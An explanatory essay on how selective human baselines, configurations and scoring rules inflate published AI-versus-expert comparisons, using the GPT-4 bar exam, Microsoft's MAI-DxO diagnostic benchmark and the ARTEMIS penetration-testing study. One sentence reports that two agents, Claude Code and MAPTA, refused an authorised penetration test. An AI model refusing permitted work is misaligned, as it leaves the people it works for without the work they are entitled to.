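# How commercial interest distorts published comparisons of AI and human experts

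## What a comparison of AI with human experts consists of

A comparison of AI with human experts is a test that scores an AI system and a group of people on the same kind of work. Companies that sell AI publish many of these comparisons, as do the laboratories that build it, the consultancies that advise on it, universities, and the professions whose work is at stake. Most of these publishers gain or lose something by the outcome. Hospitals, law firms, investors and governments use the results to decide what to buy, fund or regulate, but few of them can rerun the test.

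A publisher can get a flattering result without reporting any false numbers. Every comparison requires decisions about which people to compare with the AI system, what tools and how much time those people get, which tasks to set, who scores the answers, and which version of the system to report. Each decision is usually defensible by itself, but each can change the result substantially. The people's score under the conditions they had is the *human baseline*. It is a *selective baseline* if the choice of people, tools or time limits favours the result the publisher wants. The public mostly sees the *headline figure*, the one number from a study that announcements and news reports repeat, without the five decisions behind it.

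### The five choices

The meaning of "human level" depends on which humans are measured. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI researchers tend to sample whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students or paid online workers. It proposes using the world population instead. On its scale, a question's level is L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of all living people who would answer it correctly. With a base B of 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Because nobody has tested the whole world, the paper uses a language model to estimate p from the results of groups that did take the test, which introduces error. For most practical decisions, the world population is also the wrong comparison group, because someone choosing between an AI system and a lawyer wants to know how the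 system compares with lawyers.

Readers often can't check what tools and time the people had, because publishers rarely report them. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Only 49 of the reports have a human baseline, and of those, one gives a time limit and one gives the screen resolution. Romero and colleagues summarise the faults that Wei and colleagues found to be pervasive in a 2025 review of human baselines across AI evaluation: small or convenience samples, people and models working on different sets of questions, and scores without any margin of uncertainty. Mismatched questions are probably the most damaging, since a gap between the scores may then reflect only that one set was harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, requires developers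 to state how many people took part, what qualified them and how they were recruited.

Experts increasingly use AI as a tool. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that most evaluations compare AI alone with people alone, although people at work can use the AI. They cite an experiment in which people and AI together appraised medical evidence more accurately than either did separately. They also cite research in which an AI teammate made coordination worse, so a reader can't assume that people working with AI would outperform both people alone and AI alone.

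The same model can score near the top of the scale or near the bottom, depending on the tasks and the scoring rule. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 91.7% on one of its benchmarks, with perfect scores on 43% of the tasks, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey on GPT 5.5, Clio vs the Status Quo, Legal Innovators +* (2026). In Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, the same model passes 2.1% of tasks, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passes 7.1%. That benchmark has different tasks, and the work passes only if it satisfies every item in an expert's rubric, down to the citations. Many good memos would fail under that rule. Both scores are correct, but neither shows how GPT-5.5 compares with lawyers until some lawyers have done the same tasks under the same rule.

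How well people appear to do on a benchmark depends partly on who wrote the answer key. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 online participants a sample of questions from nine AI benchmarks and compared their answers with the official ones. On average they agreed 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, which asks whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, worse than a coin toss. A model that had learned to answer like the people who wrote the labels would "beat humans" there, but the result would show only that two groups of people disagree. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective topics such as irony and morals, so their average doesn't apply to exams with settled answers, though it does apply to some extent to essays.

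The last part of a comparison is the *configuration*, one particular set-up of an AI system: the model, its instructions, its tools and its budget. Developers can test several and advertise one. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the 50.3% headlined in the team's earlier work, for an older OpenAI model on bar exam questions, came from the best prompt and settings, while the averages across all settings were between 42% and 46%. Some of a gap like that comes from selection alone. If ten set-ups are equally good but their scores are noisy, the best score will still be higher than the average.

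### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known comparison of AI with a profession involved all five choices. It tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old, but the people who ran it and the person who re-analysed it both gave enough detail for a reader to follow the arithmetic.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the score as 298 out of 400, roughly the 90th percentile. The previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 213, roughly the 10th percentile. OpenAI called its percentiles conservative because it had used the lower end of each percentile range.

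The Uniform Bar Exam takes twelve hours over two days. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents. In most states that use the exam, 270 points is enough to pass. Katz and Bommarito, two legal scholars, tested GPT-4 on the exam with Casetext, a legal AI company. LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023) noted that Casetext had just launched a legal assistant and had confirmed that GPT-4 powered it. The version that Katz and colleagues published in 2024 gives GPT-4's total score as 297.

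Their paper is mainly about whether GPT-4 passed. The percentile appeared in a footnote to an early draft, which pointed to an online chart. Martínez (2024) tried to find that chart in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles for it, but Illinois published charts for its own, similar exam until 2019. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

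Comparing GPT-4's bar exam score with those of February test-takers raises its percentile, because most of them are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they score lower. The median in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July. On the July chart, GPT-4's score of 298 drops to about the 68th percentile.

The July exam also includes repeat takers, who make up roughly 23% of the total nationally. To exclude them, Martínez modelled the scores of first-time takers as a normal distribution. Official data gave a mean of 143.8 for the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the written half to match, so the mean for the whole exam is 287.6. Martínez calculated the standard deviation from the pass rate as σ = (x − μ)/z, where x is the passing score, μ is the mean, and z is the point on the standard normal curve that cuts off the share who failed. GPT-4's score is at the 62nd percentile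 of this distribution.

Martínez then removed everyone below 270, to compare GPT-4 only with people who had passed. His abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of this group, but his results and tables put it at the 45th. The 45th is consistent with his data on first-time takers, about 62% of whom score below GPT-4's 298 and 31% below 270. The share of the passing 69% who score below GPT-4 is therefore (62 − 31)/69, or 45%. His conversion table shows 48 for a score of 300.

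| Reference group for the same GPT-4 scores | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

To get the figure in the last cell, Martínez dropped everyone who scored below 135 on the writing half, although a real candidate can pass with weak essays and strong multiple choice. He calls this assumption implausible but expects the errors on the two halves to offset each other. More likely, the figure slightly understates GPT-4's standing, probably by a few points. The rest of the column still undermines the headline figure, because on the half of the exam that most resembles a lawyer's work, GPT-4 was below the middle of every group except the February one.

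Reference groups' scores also change from year to year. The national mean on the multiple-choice half fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026, according to TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall*. On Martínez's distribution, a fall of that size would move GPT-4's score of 158 up by two or three percentile points.

The other choices affected the comparison in both directions. Human candidates take the exam without books, but GPT-4 had trained on an enormous quantity of text, so Martínez considers its exam close to open-book. Katz and colleagues gave it the essay questions one part at a time because that drew out more detailed answers. Two of them then graded the writing against sample answers from state bars, without an official rubric, and Martínez adds that they didn't grade blind at first. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the examiners' procedure, and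 they report that outside lawyers who read samples gave marks as high or higher. Nobody knows what marks trained examiners would have given. Martínez calculates that if the true mark for writing was nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall to the 24th percentile of first-time takers on that half of the exam.

Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part of the test in 50 runs, and GPT-4 got 75.6% of answers right, close to the original 75.7%. When he tried other prompts, a bare instruction to answer the question gave 70.9%, and a prompt with worked examples gave 79.5%. Among people who passed, those two scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on multiple choice, with the configuration behind OpenAI's claim between them. OpenAI could therefore have advertised a higher score with a different prompt. The claim that GPT-4 passed also holds, by a margin of 28 points.

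### Legal exams since then

Models now do far better on tests of this kind. Andrew Blair-Stanek, Donald Tobin and colleagues at the University of Maryland have OpenAI's models take their law school's final exams and grade the answers on the same curve as their students'. An earlier model, GPT-4-turbo, got grades between B+ and D. *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s* (TaxProf Blog, 2025) reports that in spring 2025 the reasoning model o3 got three A+s and nothing below a B, even though the professors had accidentally left out part of the instructions for one exam. *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (TaxProf Blog, 2026) reports that a year later GPT-5.5 got two A+s, one B+ and five grades in between. The professors see a possible plateau but warn that eight exams are a noisy sample. The grading scale also limits how much further improvement the exams can show.

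Results on other exams are similar. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* documents the first perfect result by a language model on the Law School Admission Test, where GPT-4 had reached about the 88th percentile. Changing the prompt made no meaningful difference, but switching off the model's reasoning before it answered lowered its performance by up to 8 percentage points. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026), which promotes the company's own legal AI, reports that the three general-purpose rivals missed between 13 and 23 of 200 bar exam questions. Descrybe had a commercial interest in making them look weak, yet they answered about 88% to 94% correctly. Katz and colleagues cite a human average of 68% on such questions.

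Julian Nyarko of Stanford led a comparison with stronger safeguards than most. Sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 questions on contract law, then judged answers without knowing whether each came from a colleague or a language model. Toohey (2026) reports in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* that the professors preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. They also flagged the AI answers as misleading or harmful far less often, according to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*. Blind grading by subject experts avoids the scoring problem in the bar exam essays, but it doesn't show how long the professors spent on each answer. Judging by Harvey's 7.1%, AI seems to do worse on long pieces of legal work, though Harvey's ranking omits the Claude Fable models that led Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* in October 2026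 with accuracy above 88%.

### Who gains from which result

Companies that sell AI products, such as Casetext and Descrybe, benefit when AI outperforms people, and benefit a little more when their own product outperforms other AI. Harvey's incentives are less simple because it builds on other companies' models, so low scores for those models on their own need not hurt it.

The laboratories that build the models want impressive results for the same reason vendors do. They can also gain from alarming ones, because a finding that a model is dangerously good at something may bring the laboratory attention from governments or customers for its defensive products. Consultancies sell advice about adoption, so they profit from reports of large gains, and also from reports that most companies are adopting AI badly. Firms that sell human expertise, such as testers or advisers, do better if clients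 believe that machines fall short. Companies that recruit experts to write training material for AI benefit most from findings of a shortfall that more expert material might fix.

Professional bodies have an interest in reassuring their members. The New York State Bar Association invited Martínez to speak at one of its courses and then published Alexander's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (2024). Academics want attention and publications, which they can get by reporting a startling result or by refuting one. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), Illinois Tech's press release about a paper by one of its own professors, describes the model as performing legal tasks "on par with or better than humans", which is more than an exam can show.

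None of this establishes that any particular figure is wrong. Studies tend to favour the product of whoever paid for them, a pattern known from drug trials as the sponsorship effect, and this is a reason to check their figures. In the bar exam case, OpenAI had a model to launch and Casetext had a product that ran on it, so the same commercial interest applied to every result. Yet a replication matched the multiple-choice score almost exactly, the essay marks remain in doubt, and the percentile was discredited only after somebody found the February chart. A lack of commercial interest doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Martínez declared no conflict of interest, and his abstract still gives the wrong percentile for the people who passed.

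## Microsoft's diagnostic system against general physicians

GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam fell when an outsider changed the comparison group. Microsoft's diagnostic system is a rarer case because the company itself later changed the human baseline and published the less flattering result.

On 30 June 2025 Microsoft AI announced the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses a patient by asking questions and ordering tests. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that it solved 85.5% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%. The headline figure was an accuracy "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians. Fortune (2025) repeated it within days and added, mistakenly, that Microsoft had trained the system on the US medical licensing exam.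 Microsoft did not train a model for MAI-DxO, which is a set of instructions that makes an existing language model, OpenAI's o3 in the best version, work through a case in a fixed way.

### How the benchmark works

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test behind the announcement. All fifteen authors list Microsoft AI as their affiliation. They built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, because earlier medical tests gave a model the whole write-up of a case at once, often with a list of possible answers. A doctor with a real patient has to decide what to find out, and in what order.

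The 304 cases are consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025, taken from a series in the journal in which each article follows one real patient's care through to a diagnosis. The diagnoses range from Covid pneumonia to a tumour that lowered a newborn's blood sugar. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. On each later turn, the participant, a doctor or an AI system, can ask questions, order specific tests, or commit to one final diagnosis.

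A language model called the gatekeeper, OpenAI's o4-mini, has the full case file and releases a finding only when a participant requests it. Under rules that doctors wrote, it reports test results without interpreting them and refuses requests as vague as "blood work". In pilot runs, participants often ordered tests that the published case didn't mention. A reply of "not available" would have hinted that they were on the wrong track, so the researchers had the gatekeeper invent a result that fitted the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Physicians then read 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

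Another model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the journal's on a five-point scale, and only scores of 4 and 5 count as correct. A 5 means the same disease or a more specific version of it. A 4 means the right disease with a detail missing, but treatment would stay largely the same. A 3 means the right general category with an error that would change the patient's tests or outlook.

The judge was o3, so in Microsoft's best configuration the same model produced the diagnoses and graded them. This could have biased the grades in the system's favour, but the researchers' check found no sign of that. Microsoft's in-house physicians graded 112 diagnoses, half from the system and half from the doctors. They disagreed with the judge on five, and thought it too strict on four of those. Outside physicians would have made a better check, but errors on that scale can't produce a gap of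 65 percentage points.

SDBench also estimates the cost of each diagnosis. A round of questions counts as one $300 visit, and software matches each test to a billing code and looks up its price in a large US health system's 2023 price list. Nori and colleagues describe the totals as first-order approximations.

MAI-DxO uses one language model to play a panel of five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests a round that would best tell those diseases apart. Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis, Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would add little, and Dr. Checklist looks for invalid test names and inconsistent reasoning. After they debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives a diagnosis.

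The researchers illustrate the benefit with a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons a patient could find in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the diagnosis for $795.

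In one configuration, the panel works under a budget and can cancel a test after seeing its estimated price. In another, it has no budget. The 85.5% in the announcement is the score of an "ensemble", which runs several unbudgeted panels in parallel and has one more panel choose among their answers.

### The doctors and the ban on references

Microsoft recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions to the same gatekeeper through a chat window. They worked only on the 56 newest cases, the *held-out test set*, which the researchers kept from the development team until the system was finished. The doctors made 764 diagnoses and got 19.9% right. The best doctor scored 41%.

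The doctors had no formal time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study period. Each doctor did about 36 cases, averaging 11.8 minutes, 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case, for a total of roughly seven hours. King and Nori say cases like these often need several specialists to diagnose, so asking for as many as possible probably acted as a time limit. Doctors who spent more on tests also tended to be more accurate, though with wide variation, as one would expect if some settled for an early guess.

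The researchers told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source. King and Nori acknowledge that the doctors also worked without textbooks or colleagues. Nori and colleagues give three reasons for the ban: the original cases are online, so a doctor could have looked up the answer; some search engines now display AI-written summaries, which might have hinted at the answer; and they wanted to measure doctors' own diagnostic ability. King and Nori call the result a "fair comparison to raw human performance".

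The worry that physicians would look up the answers is reasonable, but it doesn't justify so wide a ban. A textbook printed before 2024 can't contain a case from 2025. The researchers could have supplied an offline reference library or blocked the journal's website. Nori and colleagues also write, when discussing whether models might have memorised the cases, that the journal keeps them behind a paywall. The paywall would make cheating harder than the researchers imply in arguing for the ban, though some searches could still turn up an answer.

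Barring the doctors from using chatbots is easier to defend, since a test of a doctor using a chatbot no longer measures the doctor's ability alone. But Kulveit and colleagues' objection to such comparisons still applies.

The appeal to raw performance is weaker because, as with GPT-4 on the bar exam, the test was close to open-book for the AI. Its training almost certainly included much of what the doctors would have looked up. Measuring raw human ability is legitimate, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system needs to know how it compares with doctors who have their usual tools. For that purpose, the 2025 comparison used a selective baseline, because the choice of doctors, the ban on their usual tools and the pace all lowered the human score.

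Two facts count in Microsoft's favour. Most of the 56 held-out cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and the AI systems tended to do better on them than on the full 304, which makes it less likely that o3 scored well by memorising cases. The announcement also slightly understated the AI's lead by comparing its score on all 304 cases with the doctors' score on the 56.

### How much the panel added

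Plain o3, with a prompt of a few lines and no panel, scored 78.6% (239 of the 304 cases), almost four times the doctors' average. The unbudgeted panel raised this to 81.9%, or ten more cases, but the gain was not statistically significant in Nori and colleagues' own test. The ensemble solved 21 more cases than plain o3, a statistically significant gain. The panel helped weaker models much more, and it added 11 points on average across the models tested. Even so, OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 49.3% without it, ahead of the best doctor. The fourfold advantage therefore reflects the ability of language models in general more than that of the product Microsoft was announcing.

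The unbudgeted panel cost much less than o3 alone, at an estimated $4,735 a case compared with $7,850. A budgeted version solved 79.9% of cases at $2,396 a case, about a fifth less than the doctors' $2,963.

King and Nori wrote that MAI-DxO had higher accuracy and lower testing costs than physicians, which is true of the budgeted version. But the 85.5% accuracy in the same announcement came from the ensemble, which cost $7,184 a case, more than twice as much as the physicians. A reader who combined the two claims would wrongly imagine that Microsoft had tested a system that was 85.5% accurate and had lower testing costs than physicians.

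The weaker claim that MAI-DxO is more *cost-effective* than doctors is better supported. A doctor who gives up early spends little but is usually wrong. Total spending per correct diagnosis was about $14,900 for the doctors, $8,400 for the ensemble and $3,000 for the budgeted panel.

Nobody outside Microsoft could check any of this at the time. King and Nori described SDBench and MAI-DxO as research demonstrations that were not publicly available, and said they were submitting the work for peer review. They also had a market in mind. Their announcement mentions more than 50 million health-related sessions a day across Microsoft's consumer AI products and ends with an invitation to apply for jobs.

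### The second comparison, with textbooks and the internet

*Science* published the peer-reviewed study on 22 October 2026, the same day that Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) came out. According to International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026), MAI-DxO solved 83% of the 304 journal cases. Generalist physicians solved 22% without references and 36% when they could consult them. The references were textbooks and the internet, according to Lapid's Reuters report, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

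The ban therefore mattered, because references raised the doctors' score by 14 points and cut the AI's lead from 61 points to 47. The system went from being 3.8 times as accurate as the doctors to 2.3 times as accurate. The ratio fell more steeply than the lead in points because the doctors started from a low score. Log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), are a better way to compare results like these than multiples.

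The ban was meant to stop doctors from finding the published cases online. If doctors with internet access had simply been doing that, they would have scored far higher than 36%. Some may have found a few, in which case honest use of references added less than 14 points. The experiment that Nori and colleagues had treated as too risky still turned out to be workable.

*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology column 字母榜 that draws on the study's public manuscript, reports that the AI panel had also changed and now ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 instead of o3. The table gives accuracy on the 304 journal cases and estimated cost per case. The 2025 doctors worked on only the 56 newest cases.

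| | 2025 accuracy | 2025 cost | 2026 accuracy | 2026 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists without references | 19.9% | $2,963 | 22% | – |
| Generalists with references | – | – | 36% | $4,725 |
| Plain model (o3, then GPT-5) | 78.6% | $7,850 | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| Panel | 81.9% | $4,735 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| Ensemble of panels | 85.5% | $7,184 | – | – |

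The system's reported score fell from 85.5% to 83% between the two papers, although its underlying model was newer, probably because the first figure came from the ensemble and the second from a single panel. The single panel's score rose by about a point and the plain model's hardly changed, so the gap between the system and the doctors narrowed almost entirely because the doctors scored higher.

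The AI scores may be flat because some of the journal's diagnoses can't be reached from simulated findings, or because the judge marks down acceptable answers, as Microsoft's physicians thought it did in four cases. GPT-5 was also more than a year old when *Science* published, and OpenAI had since released GPT-5.5. Because journals are slow to publish, a careful comparison usually describes an AI system that its users have already replaced, so the 83% is more likely to understate than overstate how well current systems perform.

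GPT-5 with the panel solved 13 more cases than GPT-5 without it. *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026), a short comment by a physician who also founded a health AI company, concludes that the gains come largely from the underlying models. The accuracy results support that conclusion, but the panel again made a larger difference to cost, saving almost $3,000 a case compared with GPT-5 alone.

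Lapid reports that the researchers found diagnosis costs less when the orchestrator plans the tests than when doctors do. As in 2025, this depends on the configuration. The panel that scored 83.2% cost about 15% more than doctors with references, while the budgeted panel, which scored 80.9%, cost less than half as much. Few buyers would mind giving up two points of accuracy for that saving, so Microsoft would have lost little by advertising one configuration for both its accuracy and cost claims.

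Most news outlets used the tougher human baseline, doctors with references. Lapid wrote "more than twice as accurate", and International Business Times put the 36% in its headline. But one news site's report of 23 October, *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), led with a multiple that holds only against doctors without references.

The accounts by Reuters, EconoTimes and 字母榜 all omit how many doctors took part in the second study, how long they had for each case, and who or what judged their answers. How much readers can conclude from the 36% depends on those details. If the doctors again averaged under twelve minutes a case, now with a textbook to consult, more time might raise their score further. They spent $4,725 a case, about 60% more than the doctors without references spent in 2025, which suggests that they did work differently.

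### Rare diseases, specialists and healthy patients

Common illnesses explain most symptoms, and The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, a sceptical article about the first result, asked whether the system was only good at diagnosing rare ones. The *Science* study partly answers this with a second set of cases, which EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes as more typical of emergency departments. 字母榜 gives their number as 325. MAI-DxO diagnosed about 80% of them correctly and the physicians about 47%.

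The most useful result in either paper is probably the AI's 33-point lead on patients much more like those doctors see every day. That is about half the lead Microsoft announced in 2025. The lead was smaller because the doctors did much better on these ordinary patients, while the system's score barely changed.

The emergency cases probably don't show how well the system handles healthy patients. Nori and colleagues concede that none of the journal's cases involves a healthy person or a harmless condition, so the benchmark can't measure false positives, meaning diagnoses of disease in people who don't have it. Lapid writes that the newer cases come from a database of emergency room admissions, and hospitals seldom admit healthy people. A system that never declared a patient healthy could still score well on both sets, but in a family practice it would send healthy people for tests and treatment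 they didn't need.

Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) also objected that the doctors weren't specialists working together. Nori and colleagues had already argued that no single doctor could master the full range of the journal's cases, and had asked whether AI should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. They also suggested that the gains may matter most to clinicians in remote or poorly equipped places.

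That is a good reply where the alternative to the AI is a lone generalist, as it is for many patients. It doesn't support the claim that AI beats doctors at hard cases in general, because hospitals don't leave hard cases to lone generalists. Nori and colleagues give the example of an undiagnosed cancer, where a primary care physician's job is to form a first suspicion and refer the patient to an oncologist. Doctors get no credit for that on SDBench. A doctor who names the right kind of disease but gets its cause or site wrong scores 3, which counts as a failure, although the patient might well have ended up with the right specialist. Reporting how many answers scored 3 would have shown how often this happened. Counting those answers as correct would presumably have raised the doctors' score more than the AI's, which had much less room to rise.

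The remaining objection is that everything took place in a simulation. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, made a similar argument against multiple-choice tests, telling Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." SDBench is a clear improvement on those tests, but it too begins with a tidy summary, which the researchers took from a finished case. The gatekeeper answers in clinical language and returns a plausible result for any specific test. Real patients are vaguer and forget symptoms, and real tests come back late or unclear. These conditions might hurt the AI more than the doctors, who deal with such patients every day and who in the study had to work through a chat window, without seeing or examining anyone.

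Other groups have begun to produce evidence from real patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covers a study published in *Science* that April by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which an AI model also outperformed doctors. Google has tested its own diagnostic system, AMIE, at the same hospital. 字母榜 reports that 98 patients described their symptoms to AMIE by text before an appointment while doctors supervised live. That was a feasibility study, which mainly tests whether the procedure can run safely.

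This competition gives Microsoft a reason to publish strong results early. According to 字母榜, more than 100,000 clinicians were using Microsoft's Dragon Copilot assistant for notes and letters by March 2026. When the *Science* paper came out, the company announced that it was merging its medical product teams with its researchers.

Microsoft's next study will also take place at Beth Israel Deaconess. Emergency department patients will interact directly with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. Yesil names the Mayo Clinic as another site. The Boston study will test triage, or deciding which patients need a doctor first. Because it will include people with minor complaints, researchers can measure how often the system raises a false alarm, but the study won't show whether the 83% holds for real patients. Microsoft has not given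 a start date.

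## AI agents against human penetration testers

News reports on the best-known comparison of AI and human experts in computer security combined the rank of one configuration with the price of another and described the result as a single AI agent. This went further than Microsoft's announcement of its diagnostic system, which put the accuracy of one configuration next to the cost savings of another.

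A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. The owner hires testers, agrees which machines they may test, and receives a report on the weaknesses they find so it can repair them before a criminal finds them. Penetration testing is well suited to comparing people with AI because the owner can usually confirm whether a reported weakness exists, though it is harder to decide how much each weakness should count. Most of the companies that comment on these comparisons also sell human testers, automated testing or both.

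### The ARTEMIS study

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested ten security professionals and several AI agents on Stanford's computer science network, which has about 8,000 machines. The researchers came from Stanford University, Carnegie Mellon University and the AI security company Gray Swan AI. They released the study in December 2025 and later presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Earlier comparisons had mostly used puzzles or copies of known flaws, but this network was in daily use and the researchers had planted nothing in it.

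All ten professionals held security certifications, and seven reported having found flaws in widely used software. Each received a flat $2,000, a student-level account and a virtual machine with standard penetration-testing tools. The researchers asked them to work for at least ten hours and gave them access for four days. Participants were told to work as they normally would for a client, and the written instructions did not forbid AI assistants. The testers therefore kept their usual tools, unlike the doctors in Microsoft's first study. They were mainly limited by time, because most penetration tests last one to two weeks.

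The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, is a framework that runs other companies' language models. A supervisor model divides the job into tasks and hands them to sub-agents, with up to eight working at once in the study. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. The researchers tested two configurations. A1 used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. A2 switched its supervisor among five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten hours.

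They also entered six set-ups of existing agents. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled early, so these three found nothing. OpenAI's Codex ran for less than 20 minutes, and two versions of an academic agent called CyAgent ran for less than two hours.

### The scoring rule

Lin and colleagues scored each contestant by adding up the technical complexity and severity scores of all their valid findings. A critical finding earned 8 severity points, a high-severity finding 5, medium 3, low 2 and informational 1.

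Technical complexity combines two ratings from 1 to 10, one for how hard the weakness is to detect (DC) and one for how hard it is to exploit (EC). A contestant who exploits the weakness gets DC + EC, while one who only confirms that it exists gets DC − 0.2 × EC. If a weakness rates 2 for detection and 5 for exploitation, a contestant gets 7 points for exploiting it and 1 point for only confirming it.

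The researchers acknowledge that the rule is unusual. Standard practice favours the weaknesses that an attacker could most easily use, but they chose to reward difficult exploits. The table gives their results, with ranks in brackets. The ranks for valid findings, severity and complexity are each based on that column alone.

| Contestant | Total score | Valid findings | Severity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
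| Person 1 | 111.4 (1) | 13 (1=) | 44 (4) | 67.4 (1) |
| **ARTEMIS A2** | 95.2 (2) | 9 (3) | 54 (2) | 41.2 (3) |
| Person 2 | 90.0 (3) | 8 (4) | 45 (3) | 45.0 (2) |
| Person 4 | 85.8 (4) | 13 (1=) | 64 (1) | 21.8 (9) |
| Person 5 | 68.4 (5) | 7 (5=) | 41 (5) | 27.4 (4) |
| Person 3 | 65.0 (6) | 7 (5=) | 39 (6) | 26.0 (5) |
| **ARTEMIS A1** | 53.2 (7) | 6 (7=) | 29 (7=) | 24.2 (6) |
| Person 8 | 53.0 (8) | 4 (10=) | 29 (7=) | 24.0 (7=) |
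| Person 9 | 48.0 (9) | 5 (9) | 24 (11) | 24.0 (7=) |
| Person 10 | 39.0 (10) | 6 (7=) | 26 (9=) | 13.0 (10) |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 38.6 (11) | 4 (10=) | 26 (9=) | 12.6 (11) |
| Person 6 | 26.4 (12) | 3 (14=) | 18 (12) | 8.4 (14) |
| Person 7 | 25.4 (13) | 3 (14=) | 13 (13=) | 12.4 (12) |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 (14) | 4 (10=) | 13 (13=) | 10.6 (13) |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 19.4 (15) | 4 (10=) | 12 (15) | 7.4 (15) |

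### One configuration's rank and another's price

Two claims in the paper's abstract became the headline figures: ARTEMIS placed second, beating nine of ten people, and "certain ARTEMIS variants" cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Both are accurate, but they apply to different configurations of ARTEMIS.

A2 outscored nine of the ten professionals. By the researchers' own figures, its model fees came to $944.07 over 16 hours, or $59 an hour, about what a professional earns. A1 cost $291.47, or $18.21 an hour, less than a third of a professional's pay. It scored 53.2 points, below the human average of 61.2, and beat five of the ten professionals, one of them by 0.2 points.

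Journalists combined the ranking of one ARTEMIS configuration, A2, with the hourly cost of another. Desmarais (2025), in *For €15 an hour, an AI agent outperforms human hackers, study shows*, reported second place and gave $18 an hour as the cost of running ARTEMIS. A caption added that the agent caught more vulnerabilities than the humans, though two people found 13 each and A2 found nine. Security Boulevard's *For $18 an Hour Stanford's AI Agent Bested Most Human Pen Testers* made the same mistake about cost in its title. Jones (2025) had encouraged this mistake in Gray Swan's announcement, *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, by writing that AI agents can outperform seasoned professionals "at a fraction of the cost". On the paper's figures, A2 cost 98% as much per hour as a human professional.

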